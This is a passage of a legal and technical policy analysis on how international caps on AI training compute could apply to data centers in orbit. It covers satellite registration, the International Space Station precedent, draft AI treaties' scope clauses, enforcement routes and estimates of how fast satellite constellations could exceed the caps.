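The treaties' definition of a space object includes its component parts, so the state of registry has jurisdiction over the processors in a satellite even if they belong to someone else. Software and data are harder to classify. An operator may upload them years after the launch, and few people would call a set of training data a component of a satellite. Article VIII mentions objects and personnel but not information.

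A cap on large training runs governs what processors do, so a state with jurisdiction over the processors can order the operator to stop them without claiming any rights in the data. The Atlantic Council reports that Starcloud trained the first large language model in space in late 2025, and adds that nobody is sure who owns the data that orbital centers process. A regulator could have ordered Starcloud to end the run without settling that question.

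Proving how large a run was is harder, because the state of registry would want usage logs and perhaps the code and training data, which may belong to a foreign customer and contain information that another country's law protects. In JURIST's example of a SpaceX server in orbit, the United States has jurisdiction over the hardware, India or the European Union applies its own law to its residents' personal data, and the treaties do not oblige the United States to enforce foreign privacy law. Sharma sees this overlap as a sign that the legal order is failing, but overlapping claims are also common on the ground. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, calls an operator's nationality a "hook" that its home government can use to reach a data center abroad. It also warns that jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily give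 a government control of it.

Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), in *In orbit*, treat the law of the state of registry as the first layer of rules for an orbital data center, with other countries' rules on top. In their example, processing personal data from people in the EU on a satellite registered by a non-EU country might count as an international transfer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and so require special safeguards.

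Registration can also determine whether the GDPR applies. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, notes that European regulators apply it aboard ships on a member state's register, and argues that the same could hold for satellites. More often, though, privacy laws apply based on where the affected people live or where a company does business, so the server's location makes little difference. A country could likewise forbid developers on its territory to commission training runs above its cap anywhere, including on a foreign satellite.

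Such a country would still have trouble enforcing its rule against a foreign operator. Giannoni-Crystal gives the example of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which Italy's privacy regulator ordered to suspend its service in 2025. The app disappeared from app stores, but DeepSeek had no presence in the EU and its website stayed accessible. *On-Orbit Data Processing* likewise concludes that privacy rules may apply in space but that problems of jurisdiction and enforcement limit their effect. For now, orbital operators need ground stations, assets and customers on Earth, and a government can act against any of these within its reach. Giannoni-Crystal expects this leverage to weaken if links between satellites reduce the need for ground stations.

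A single job on a linked network can also run on satellites registered in several countries. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes data that travel from one country to a user in another through satellites registered elsewhere. It proposes that the software assigning work to satellites should account for legal restrictions and keep tamper-evident records. In a training run, each state of registry would have power over the portion on its own satellites, and perhaps no state would have power over the whole run.

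### The space station as a model

Governments have already divided jurisdiction over one shared machine in orbit, the International Space Station. The United States, Russia, Japan and a group of European countries supplied its connected modules, and Canada supplied a robotic arm and other equipment. The partners' 1998 agreement, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), sets out how their laws apply.

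The negotiators treated the station as a set of space objects. Had it been a single object, Zhukov explains, one partner would have registered all of it and the modules would have been component parts. Instead, each partner registers the elements it provides and keeps jurisdiction and control over them, as well as jurisdiction over its own nationals anywhere on the station. A Japanese astronaut in an American module is therefore under both countries' jurisdiction. Europe needed a special arrangement because ESA registers the European elements but is not a sovereign state and has no jurisdiction of its own. Zhukov counted 11 national jurisdictions over the European laboratory.

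For patents and other intellectual property, the agreement treats an activity in a module as having occurred in the territory of the country that registered the module. Members of a training cap could likewise agree that, for the purposes of the cap, computing aboard a satellite takes place in the territory of the state of registry. Their laws on ground data centers would then extend to orbit. The agreement's clause also suggests that the partners did not trust Article VIII alone to settle where an activity had legally occurred, though perhaps they were only being careful, since patent law depends unusually heavily on territory.

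Under other clauses, registering or owning a module does not imply ownership of the data that work aboard produces. A company from outside the partnership may use a module only if all the partners agree, and the partner that provided the module decides whether a proposed use is peaceful. These rules give states a precedent for controlling the purpose of work aboard a space object as well as its safety.

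The International Space Station is a weaker model for commercial constellations. Its partners are governments that agreed on the terms before assembly and manage the station jointly, with the United States in the lead. They made nationality the main basis for criminal jurisdiction, which doesn't help when satellites carry no people. They also promised to respect the confidentiality of users' data passing through their communication systems, and an agreement on orbital computing that copied this promise would need an exception for audits. Most importantly, dividing jurisdiction by module does not provide a total for computing spread across several countries' satellites. If five countries each registered a fifth of a training cluster, each could find that the work on its own satellites was below the limit even though the whole run exceeded it.

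### Four states and one training run

Suppose an operator incorporated in state A buys a satellite launch from a site in state B. The satellites carry processors that belong to a company from state C, and a developer in state D rents the processors to train a model above the cap.

| State | May it register the satellites? | Must it supervise the computing? | Whom or what can it regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
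| A, the operator's home | Yes, if the operator's purchase makes A a state that procured the launch | Yes, on the usual view | The operator, and the satellites if A registers them |
| B, the launch site | Yes | Probably only if it registers them | The launch, and the satellites if B registers them |
| C, the chip owner's home | Only if it had a part in procuring the launch | Doubtful | The chip owner |
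| D, the customer's home | No | Probably not | The developer |

B is certainly a Launching State. A probably is too, and both UN advice and common practice favor A's register, because A has authority over the company that runs the satellites. C, the chip owner's country, might argue that its company procured the launch of the chips, which are component parts of a space object. The argument would be plausible if the company had ordered or paid for part of the launch, but the definition of a Launching State does not mention ownership. Even if C qualified, each satellite could have only one state of registry.

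If A registers the satellites and has joined the cap, it can order the operator to stop the run without the consent of the other three states. If A registers them but has not joined, the others have to act indirectly. B can attach conditions to the launch, but it loses most of its influence once the satellites are in orbit. C can forbid its company to supply chips for runs that exceed the cap, but the company may be unable to switch off chips it has already supplied. D can punish the developer. Any of these three might prevent the run, but none has authority under Article VIII to interrupt it.

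If B has registered the satellites as a last resort, it would have jurisdiction over them, but the operator would still be in A, beyond the reach of B's police and courts. The two governments could solve this with an agreement under Article II, which allows Launching States to arrange jurisdiction and control between themselves. D could not join such an agreement because it is not a Launching State, so it would need a separate treaty, such as the one setting the cap, to obtain A's help or see the operator's logs.

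### The digital flag state proposal

One proposal would simplify this by giving the state of registry nearly exclusive authority over data. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating and legal officer of the space company Aetherflux, proposes extending Article VIII jurisdiction from the satellite to its "digital payload", on the model of a ship's flag. He worries that a bank will not send data to a satellite if the rules might change with every country the satellite passes over.

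Under Yaffe's plan, a satellite with an American license would count as American soil for privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data leave Earth or return to it, and passing over a country would have no legal effect. In exchange, operators would have to prove that the hardware is physically isolated and that nobody has tampered with it. They would do this through cryptographic attestation, a signed electronic report from the hardware that outsiders can check.

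Yaffe's plan is strongest on overflight, where it largely restates the existing position that a satellite does not enter the territory below it. Its other parts go further than the treaties do. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over an object but does not make the object part of that state's territory. That jurisdiction also depends on registration, whereas Yaffe refers to the country that licensed the satellite, which may be a different one. The United States could adopt his rule, but that would not stop the EU from regulating European companies that use American satellites.

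Yaffe wrote about privacy and export control, not training compute. His rule would help enforce a cap if the flag state had joined it, because one government would have clear authority over the computing aboard. If the flag state had not joined, the rule would weaken every other connected country's claim to authority over the training run, and operators would have more reason to register in such a state. The attestation he proposes could show that the hardware was intact and isolated without showing how many operations it had performed, and his requirement to block electronic access by foreigners might shut out foreign inspectors.

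Sharma's JURIST commentary takes the opposite approach. He wants rules that depend on what a system does, wherever it is, and he wants international law to require monitoring algorithms in the hardware that prove compliance. He too was thinking mainly of privacy, but his proposal suits a training cap better, since a monitor could be designed to count operations and report the total. Someone would have to make operators install it before launch, because nobody can fit new hardware to a satellite already in orbit.

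## How a training cap could be made to reach satellites

Registration gives a state legal power over its satellites, but no space treaty limits how much computing a satellite may do, so a training cap would have to come from an agreement about AI. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, all with ground data centers in mind. Whether each would apply to a training run in orbit depends on its wording.

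### The drafts and their limits

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is shorter, sets the same initial limit, and borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) would start at 10^27 FLOP, more than any AI system had used at the time of writing, and would also limit how fast a system may compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" made up of controls on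 chips and gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling.

| Proposal | Limit on training compute (FLOP) | Lower tier (FLOP) | Limit on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21: regulation | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22: approval and monitoring | Clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | None | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example |
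| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25: reporting | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is more than the two strictest limits would have allowed, but less than 1% of Aguirre's limit.

Even the two drafts with the same numerical cap set slightly different limits, because they count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models with shorter numbers, so an operator could argue that most of its operations do not count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

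The limits would also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and Miotti's draft has states review the thresholds annually for that reason. If a limit fell at that rate, it would drop about 240-fold over a satellite's five-year working life. An operator could launch a cluster too weak to break the cap, and a few years later the same cluster could break it easily.

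*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including most of these, but it assesses only technical feasibility and leaves legal and sovereignty questions aside. Those questions are the important ones for a satellite, because no limit applies to it unless the agreement covers it.

### What the scope clauses would cover

Neither of the two full treaty texts mentions computing in orbit, so either draft would cover a satellite only through its general wording. Scher and colleagues cite the Outer Space Treaty only as an example of a treaty that nobody has formally amended and that requires a year's notice of withdrawal.

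Article I of the draft commits each member to preventing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "within their borders and jurisdictions". The word "jurisdictions" should cover a satellite on a member's register, since Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the member jurisdiction over it. Article I concerns superintelligence and not training runs as such, but the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

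Article IV sets the limits and forbids a member to exceed them or to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. Whether this ban applies depends on who is training the model. A company incorporated in a member state is within that state's jurisdiction even if another country has registered its satellites. A foreign company whose satellites are on a member's register is a harder case, because registration gives the member jurisdiction over the satellites but not over the company. The member's general promise in Article I would probably cover that case.

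The draft's rules on chips would have a more drastic effect, probably by accident. Members must keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can physically reach, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. Chips count as one cluster if they are networked to work together on a job, so 17 satellites like Starcloud's, with one H100 each, could form a cluster above that threshold. If the coalition's technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the training facility.

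No operator could meet these conditions in orbit, so the draft, read literally, would stop its members from running any sizable AI cluster in space, even one that only answered users' questions. A government with a large orbital industry would surely ask for an exemption, and the draft does not specify what an exemption should require.

An earlier version of the training article, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would have been easier for a satellite operator to satisfy because it did not require anyone to visit the chips. It required a report before the training run and access to the code and data, and the run could go ahead if the international agency did not respond within 30 days.

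Scher and colleagues expect that chips with secure built-in monitoring could eventually remove the need to gather clusters in a few places. They think such chips need another two to five years of development. Only satellites launched after that could carry them.

Miotti's ban has no territorial limit. Each state "undertakes to prohibit" the development, possession and use of AI systems above the threshold, by civilians or the military. A state can prohibit only what it has legal power over, but that includes its companies and the satellites on its register, so the ban would cover a training run in orbit. States must also report the amount and location of large concentrations of AI hardware, and this duty does not exclude hardware in orbit. Verification is the weak point, because states agree only to negotiate access for independent evaluators "within their borders". A satellite is outside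 every state's borders, so the draft would leave evaluators without access to the machines in orbit.

Aguirre would have "jurisdictions hosting AI systems" enforce the cap, and jurisdictions where large-scale training takes place collect the reports. On the ground, both descriptions clearly mean the country where the data center stands. In orbit, the state of registry could be called the host, but an operator could argue that nobody hosts a satellite. The host might also change during a training run. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* notes that regulators wrote their rules for fixed servers on the ground, whereas orbital workloads can migrate between machines.

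His cap partly makes up for this because it limits the total compute behind any output of an AI model. A host country would therefore have to bar a model trained in orbit above the limit, wherever the satellites were registered. The operator could avoid this only by also running the finished model somewhere that did not apply the cap.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a policy framework, not treaty text, so there is no comparable clause to test. It relies on tracking chips from the factory to the buyer and on limits built into the hardware. Those controls could also cover chips launched into orbit if the states running them treated a launch as another transfer to record.

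### "Jurisdiction or control"

Arms control treaties have long included wording that covers activities outside national territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 obliges each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control", and lists outer space among the environments it covers.

This was four months before the UN declaration that first set out the registering state's jurisdiction over a space object. No state can own a region of space, so "place" makes most sense if it means the spacecraft or the device itself. If that is right, governments accepted over sixty years ago that an arms control duty can continue to apply to a machine in orbit. The negotiators supplemented this phrase with a second paragraph, which forbids parties to cause, encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere.

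The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to forbid people and companies to break the rules on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction, and not to permit violations in any place under its control. The state must also extend its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. Scher and colleagues modeled their clause on challenge inspections on the convention's, which covers sites "in the territory or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a party. They did not use this wording in their article on training.

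Nuclear safeguards use a third formula. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons accepts checks on nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether within its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". These states' safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency repeat the formula. This formula suits a training cap better than the other two because it refers to activities as well as territory. A training run may involve a developer in one country and a thousand satellites, so it is hard to identify the "place" where it happens.

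All three formulas join jurisdiction and control with "or", while Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the registering state "jurisdiction and control". The "or" is useful when one state has jurisdiction over a satellite but someone else controls it. China registered several Iridium satellites that the American company Motorola controlled, and a clause like the test ban's would have bound China even though it did not control them.

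It is less obvious that the clause would also have bound the United States. "Its control" means control by the state, and a company's commands to its satellites are not normally government commands. The United States would instead have had to act because it had jurisdiction over Motorola as an American company. A clause based on "control" alone would mainly reach satellites that governments operate themselves.

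The text of a cap therefore needs to define "jurisdiction." *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* distinguishes jurisdiction based on territory from jurisdiction based on nationality, and the choice matters even for data centers on the ground. American companies operate 18% of the foreign data center projects the paper counts, but 48% when weighted by investment. Negotiators would have to decide whether a cap makes the United States responsible for those facilities, and that decision would largely settle whether it is also responsible for American satellites on foreign registers.

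### A clause for registered satellites

The most reliable route is to write satellites into the cap. A suitable clause would require each member to prevent training runs above the limit in its territory, aboard any space object on its register, and by its nationals and companies anywhere. The second part would rely on Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, so courts and government lawyers would not have to decide whether a satellite is a "place". The third would cover a company that registers its satellites in a country outside the cap. It would have to name companies expressly, because wording copied from the equivalent duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover only natural persons.

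Three further details would need attention.

The clause should count a training run as a whole, so that members cannot each report only the share on their own satellites. Scher and colleagues address a similar evasion in their chip rules, which forbid owners to link small groups of chips into a large one, but they do not specify which member must act when the groups belong to different states. The simplest answer is to make each member responsible for stopping the part of the run on its own satellites.

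The withdrawal rule would need to cover satellites. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and either remove its AI clusters "from its territory" to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. A satellite is not in the state's territory, so the state might claim it has nothing to remove. A member could register a large constellation, leave the agreement and keep the satellites. Adding "or on its register" would close this gap, and disabling the satellites would be the practical way to comply.

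International organizations that register space objects, such as the European Space Agency, also need a way to accept the cap, because Miotti's treaty is open only to states. The Registration Convention lets such an organization declare that it accepts the convention's rights and duties, and a treaty setting a cap could include the same provision.

Scher and colleagues note that governments have dealt with new problems in space the same way, by negotiating new treaties and leaving the old one unchanged. The drawback is that the clause would bind only states that ratify the whole AI agreement containing it.

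### Does Article VI require any of this?

A skeptical government might object that the space treaties contribute nothing to a training cap. Article VI requires states to assure that national activities conform to "the provisions set forth in the present Treaty", and those provisions do not limit computing. The Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and requires states to have due regard to one another's interests, but a company can train a very large model without placing a weapon in orbit or interfering with anyone else's activities. On this view, a state that licenses the training has complied with Article VI.

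The best reply is that Article III of the Treaty brings in other law. In UNOOSA's text, it requires states to carry on their space activities "in accordance with international law, including the Charter of the United Nations". A treaty that sets a training cap is international law for the states that join it, so for those states a run above the cap would violate Article III. Article VI would then oblige them to prevent the run, because national activities must conform to the Treaty's provisions, including Article III.

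The argument is mostly sound, but two of its steps are weak. First, "international law" in Article III could mean only the general rules that bind every state. The reference to the UN Charter suggests that the phrase also includes treaties, because the Charter is one, although nearly every state belongs to it. Second, Article III refers to activities that states carry on, so private missions may fall outside it on the narrower readings of Article VI.

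A more serious difficulty is that the reply is nearly circular. It works only for a state that has accepted the cap, and the cap already requires that state to stop the run. Article III would only make the same conduct a second breach. That has some value, since a state that broke the cap could not claim that space law alone governs space activities. It might even allow a party to the Outer Space Treaty that had not joined the cap to complain about a member's breach, though most governments would resist the idea that joining a small agreement gives them duties to all 118 parties to the Treaty.

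The objection is therefore correct that Article VI contains no cap, but this matters little to states that have agreed to one. The new treaty would set the limit, and the space treaties would provide the states' authority over the satellites and operators. The objection is much stronger against attempts to derive a limit from Article VI without negotiating one.

### Licenses, registers and resolutions

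A government could put the cap into its own licenses without waiting for a treaty. Article VI requires authorization but leaves the conditions to each state, so a regulator whose domestic law gives it the power could forbid training runs above a stated limit and require the operator to prove that it had complied.

Aguirre lists hardware features that would help with the proof. Metering would require a chip to get new permission after a set number of operations, and a list of approved connections would keep a cluster from growing by linking to other chips. In what he calls attested training, the hardware produces a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute used to train a model. His reporting scheme starts with quarterly good-faith estimates and later moves to cryptographic proof. A satellite regulator would have to ask for the cryptographic proof before launch.

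The license condition should refer to the training limit in force at any given time, not to a fixed number. Otherwise, a license granted this year would keep this year's limit for the life of the satellite. The main drawback is that if only one country imposed the condition, its companies would have a reason to apply for licenses elsewhere.

Registration could make orbital computing more visible but could not limit it. Article IV(2) of the Registration Convention allows states to send the UN additional information about their registered space objects, and Scher and colleagues' draft offers a model for what to include. Under the draft, members keep a separate register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each large cluster, along with the links between them, and update it every 90 days. Members of a cap could add the same data to their satellites' entries on the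 UN register, giving the orbit instead of an address.

However, states register a satellite only after launch. Scher and colleagues want to require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and approval before the move begins. A launch is the last chance to stop a chip from leaving Earth, so a cap would need the information before then. An amendment to the convention could require earlier registration, but states willing to accept one could more easily put the rule in the cap itself.

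Verifying that chips have been destroyed is a smaller problem of the same kind. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. Satellites usually burn up in the atmosphere, where nobody can examine the remains. The Registration Convention already requires states to give notice when an object is no longer in orbit, and that notice could serve as the certificate.

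A UN General Assembly resolution would be easier to obtain than a treaty, but it could only recommend a cap. It might still be a useful first step, as the Assembly's 1963 declaration was for the Outer Space Treaty.

Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member, and the Council has used this power to make general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. A similar resolution could require all states to prevent training runs above a limit, including on satellites under their jurisdiction, and the reference to the Charter in Article III of the Outer Space Treaty would make clear that the resolution applied in space. The Council would first have to find a threat to peace, and any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution.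 Two of them, the United States and China, have companies building orbital data centers. This route would work only if both countries agreed on a cap, which the resolution could then extend to almost every state.

| Route | Whom it would bind | Could it forbid a run in orbit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty with a clause on registered satellites | Its members | Yes | Needs ratification and leaves outsiders free |
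| Article III of the Outer Space Treaty | States that have already accepted a cap | Only by repeating the cap's own ban | Adds little to the cap |
| License condition | Operators that the state licenses | Yes | Operators can apply elsewhere |
| Extra data under Article IV(2) | Nobody, unless states agree to send it | No | Arrives after launch |
| Amended Registration Convention | Parties that accept the amendment | Possible, but an odd place for a ban | Slow |
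| General Assembly resolution | Nobody | No | Only a recommendation |
| Security Council resolution | All UN members | Yes | Any permanent member can veto it |

These routes can be combined. A treaty clause would create the duty, licenses would apply it to operators, and registration data would help other members identify which satellites to ask about.

### States that never accept the cap

The cap is not law for a country that never joins it, so that country cannot breach it, even under Article III. The country could also point to Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves space free for all states to use. A cap might in time become customary law if nearly all states followed it because they believed the law required them to. That usually takes many years, and a state that objected throughout could remain exempt.

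Some governments might accept the rules without joining the agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, chiefly because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. A country that hosted satellite operators could make a similar promise for the satellites on its register.

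If a country refused altogether, members would have to rely on what the operator needs from them. Scher and colleagues' draft would presumptively deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, which would make it hard to build an orbital cluster. Miotti's draft would ban possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them, so a company could not train one in orbit and then sell it in a member country. Members would also keep their power over launches from their territory and over their own developers.

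Hardware could extend the cap to some satellites that the law does not reach. Aguirre describes chips that change their behavior or shut down depending on where they are. A ground station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a chip had to show at regular intervals that it was within 100 kilometers of a ground station, it could not do so from orbit, because satellites fly higher than that. This would be true whichever country had registered the satellite. The method would work only for chips whose makers had built in the restriction, and a state with its own chip industry could make chips without it.

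MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that signatories do not have to enforce the ban on countries that have not signed, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others to do so. Under the draft, these measures start with steps such as sanctions and can escalate to cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware. Signatories promise not to treat such actions as provocations.

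That promise would not bind the country whose satellite was attacked. Article III would work against the cap's members, because it applies the UN Charter's restrictions on force to space. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Few governments would readily accept that a training run on a satellite is an armed attack.

An uncooperative state could also cause members to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap that NATO countries and China have signed but some weaker states have not. To test the withdrawal terms, he supposes that an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center. The fastest construction of a large AI data center so far took about four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw on four months'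 notice so that they can stay ahead of the outsider.

Satellites could upset this calculation. An outsider that already had a large enough constellation in orbit for inference could switch it to training without building anything, and might finish the run before members' notice periods for withdrawal ended. Members also could not easily leave at once by claiming a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows that claim only for changes the parties did not foresee, and a clause on satellites in the cap would be good evidence that they had foreseen this one.

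## Whether orbital systems could cross a training cap

A country that hasn't joined a training cap could use its satellites to overtake the members only if those satellites could train a large model. No satellite in orbit today comes close to being able to do so. Fairly small groups of the satellites SpaceX plans to build could exceed the stricter caps, unless the links between them prove too slow.

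### What has flown and what companies plan

Starcloud's 60 kg satellite carries one H100, which can train only a small language model in a reasonable time. Most companies have published more about how many satellites they want than about computing power. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) gathers many of the planned fleet sizes to study how such satellites would change the night sky.

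| System | Stage | Published size or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | Launched in 2025 | One H100 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | 12 satellites in orbit | 2,800 satellites planned |
| Project Suncatcher (Google) | First launches possible in 2027 | Satellites with Google's own AI chips, flying about a kilometer apart or less |
| Starcloud constellation | License application | Up to 88,000 satellites |
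| Blue Origin constellation | License application | 51,600 satellites |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | US license since November 2026 | Up to 1 million satellites, with an average of 120 kW of computing power each in the first design |

SpaceX has published the most useful figures. According to *Starmind*, its page on the constellation, the first satellite design, AI1, supplies its computers with an average of 120 kW and a peak of 150 kW. Lasers will connect the satellites, and SpaceX hopes to start deploying thousands of them as soon as late 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk compared one AI1 to a single Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of recent AI processors that draws around 140 kW on the ground.

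### How long a forbidden run would take

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, the chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

4 × 10^14 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per year

At that rate, Starcloud's satellite would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest cap in the draft agreements.

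AI1 can carry any manufacturer's chips, so its power is a better starting point than a chip count. Suppose an H100 uses 1.5 kW, including its share of the memory, networking and other electronics. An average of 120 kW would then run 80 H100s, and one satellite would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year. A thousand satellites would reach that total in about nine hours if they could work together without delay.

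| System | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 years | 800 years | 8,000 years | 80,000 years |
| One AI1 satellite | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 AI1 satellites | 9 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10,000 AI1 satellites | 50 minutes | 9 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |

Newer chips would shorten these times. A GB300 rack holds 72 processors, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. A satellite carrying that hardware at 120 kW would need roughly half as long.

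A satellite's lifetime also limits how much computing it can do. If it loses 9% of its chips each year and lasts five years, as Forethought assumes, it will do about four years' worth of full-power computing. With H100s, that comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for one satellite to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP on its own, but not a cap of 10^25.

The limits on hardware would apply even sooner. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and a single AI1 satellite would have five times that computing power. Reaching Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would take about 1,250 satellites running at peak speed.

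### Training over laser links

These calculations assume that satellites can exchange data as fast as they compute, which they cannot. Forethought therefore expects early systems to be limited to inference, in which each satellite can answer a different user's question alone. In training, groups of chips typically work on different pieces of text at the same time and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They must then combine these corrections, called gradients, before starting the next step.

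Commercial laser links between satellites carry roughly 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. If a thousand AI1 satellites each held a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and together processed 10 million tokens per step, the calculation for each step would take about 0.2 seconds. The gradients would fill 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and under a common method of combining them, every satellite would send about twice that amount. Sending that much would take 32 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, so the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

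Reaching 10^24 FLOP requires about 167,000 such steps.

| Speed of each link | How often satellites exchange gradients | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Every step | 9 hours |
| 1 terabit per second | Every step | 1 week |
| 100 gigabits per second | Every step | 2 months |
| 100 gigabits per second | Every 100 steps | 1 day |
| 1 gigabit per second | Every step | 17 years |

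No company would choose to waste its chips like this while it could train on the ground. But Forethought's conclusion is about whether orbital training can compete with ground training, and a developer trying to escape a cap has no lawful way to do the run on the ground. Two months might be acceptable to that developer. Using fewer satellites would hardly slow the run, because sending data takes most of the time. At 100 gigabits per second, a hundred satellites would also need about two months, and ten would need about three.

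Slow links are a stronger barrier to much larger runs. With the same model and amount of text per step, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 17 years over links of 100 gigabits per second. Processing more text per step would reduce the number of exchanges, but this would help only up to a point because very large batches make training less efficient.

Exchanging gradients less often would help more, and researchers are working on it because it would also let distant data centers on the ground train together. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the result worse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that distributed training might let developers spread a dangerous run across clusters that are each small enough to be legal. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering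 their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Watching traffic would work poorly in orbit, because satellites pass data to each other over the operator's own lasers instead of through an outside provider.

Two designs would address the problem directly. Suncatcher's satellites would fly close together, where Google thinks a pair of laser terminals could carry 1 to 2 terabits per second, but the satellites would have to hold their formation and point their lasers precisely. Starcloud wants to dock modules of about 40 MW to a central structure and connect them physically, an assembly nobody has attempted in orbit.

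Broken chips are a lesser obstacle. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, and technicians replaced the failed parts while training continued from saved copies of the model. Nobody could replace parts in orbit, but at the failure rate Forethought uses, a thousand AI1 satellites would lose only about 1.5% of their chips in two months. Radiation can also corrupt a calculation. Forethought expects error-correcting memory to handle nearly all such errors, but acknowledges that there is little data on training in orbit.

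### How much computing may reach orbit

In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and 1,095 launches during 2031 put about 4 GW of computing in orbit. New data centers on the ground might add perhaps 100 GW by 2030. In the fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable by 2027, the fleet makes more than 10,000 launches, and orbit holds up to 100 GW of computing by the end of 2030. Even the slow scenario's 4 GW would require about 33,000 satellites like AI1.

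Glenn Canales, a satellite industry analyst, expects much less. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, predicts a demonstration program and perhaps a pilot fleet. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 GW of orbital computing a year will require thousands of launches annually, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models. The most favorable makes orbital computing about 50% more expensive than an equivalent data center on Earth, and the least favorable more than triples the cost. (He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's license.)

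Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* that an orbital data center needs 34 to 59 kg of spacecraft per kilowatt of computing, including 29 kg of solar panels, batteries and radiators. At 40 kg per kilowatt, building and launching the spacecraft would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match costs on the ground. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs at least three times as much. SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton is only about 14 kg per kilowatt, so either SpaceX has found a way to save a lot of weight or its satellite will weigh more than planned.

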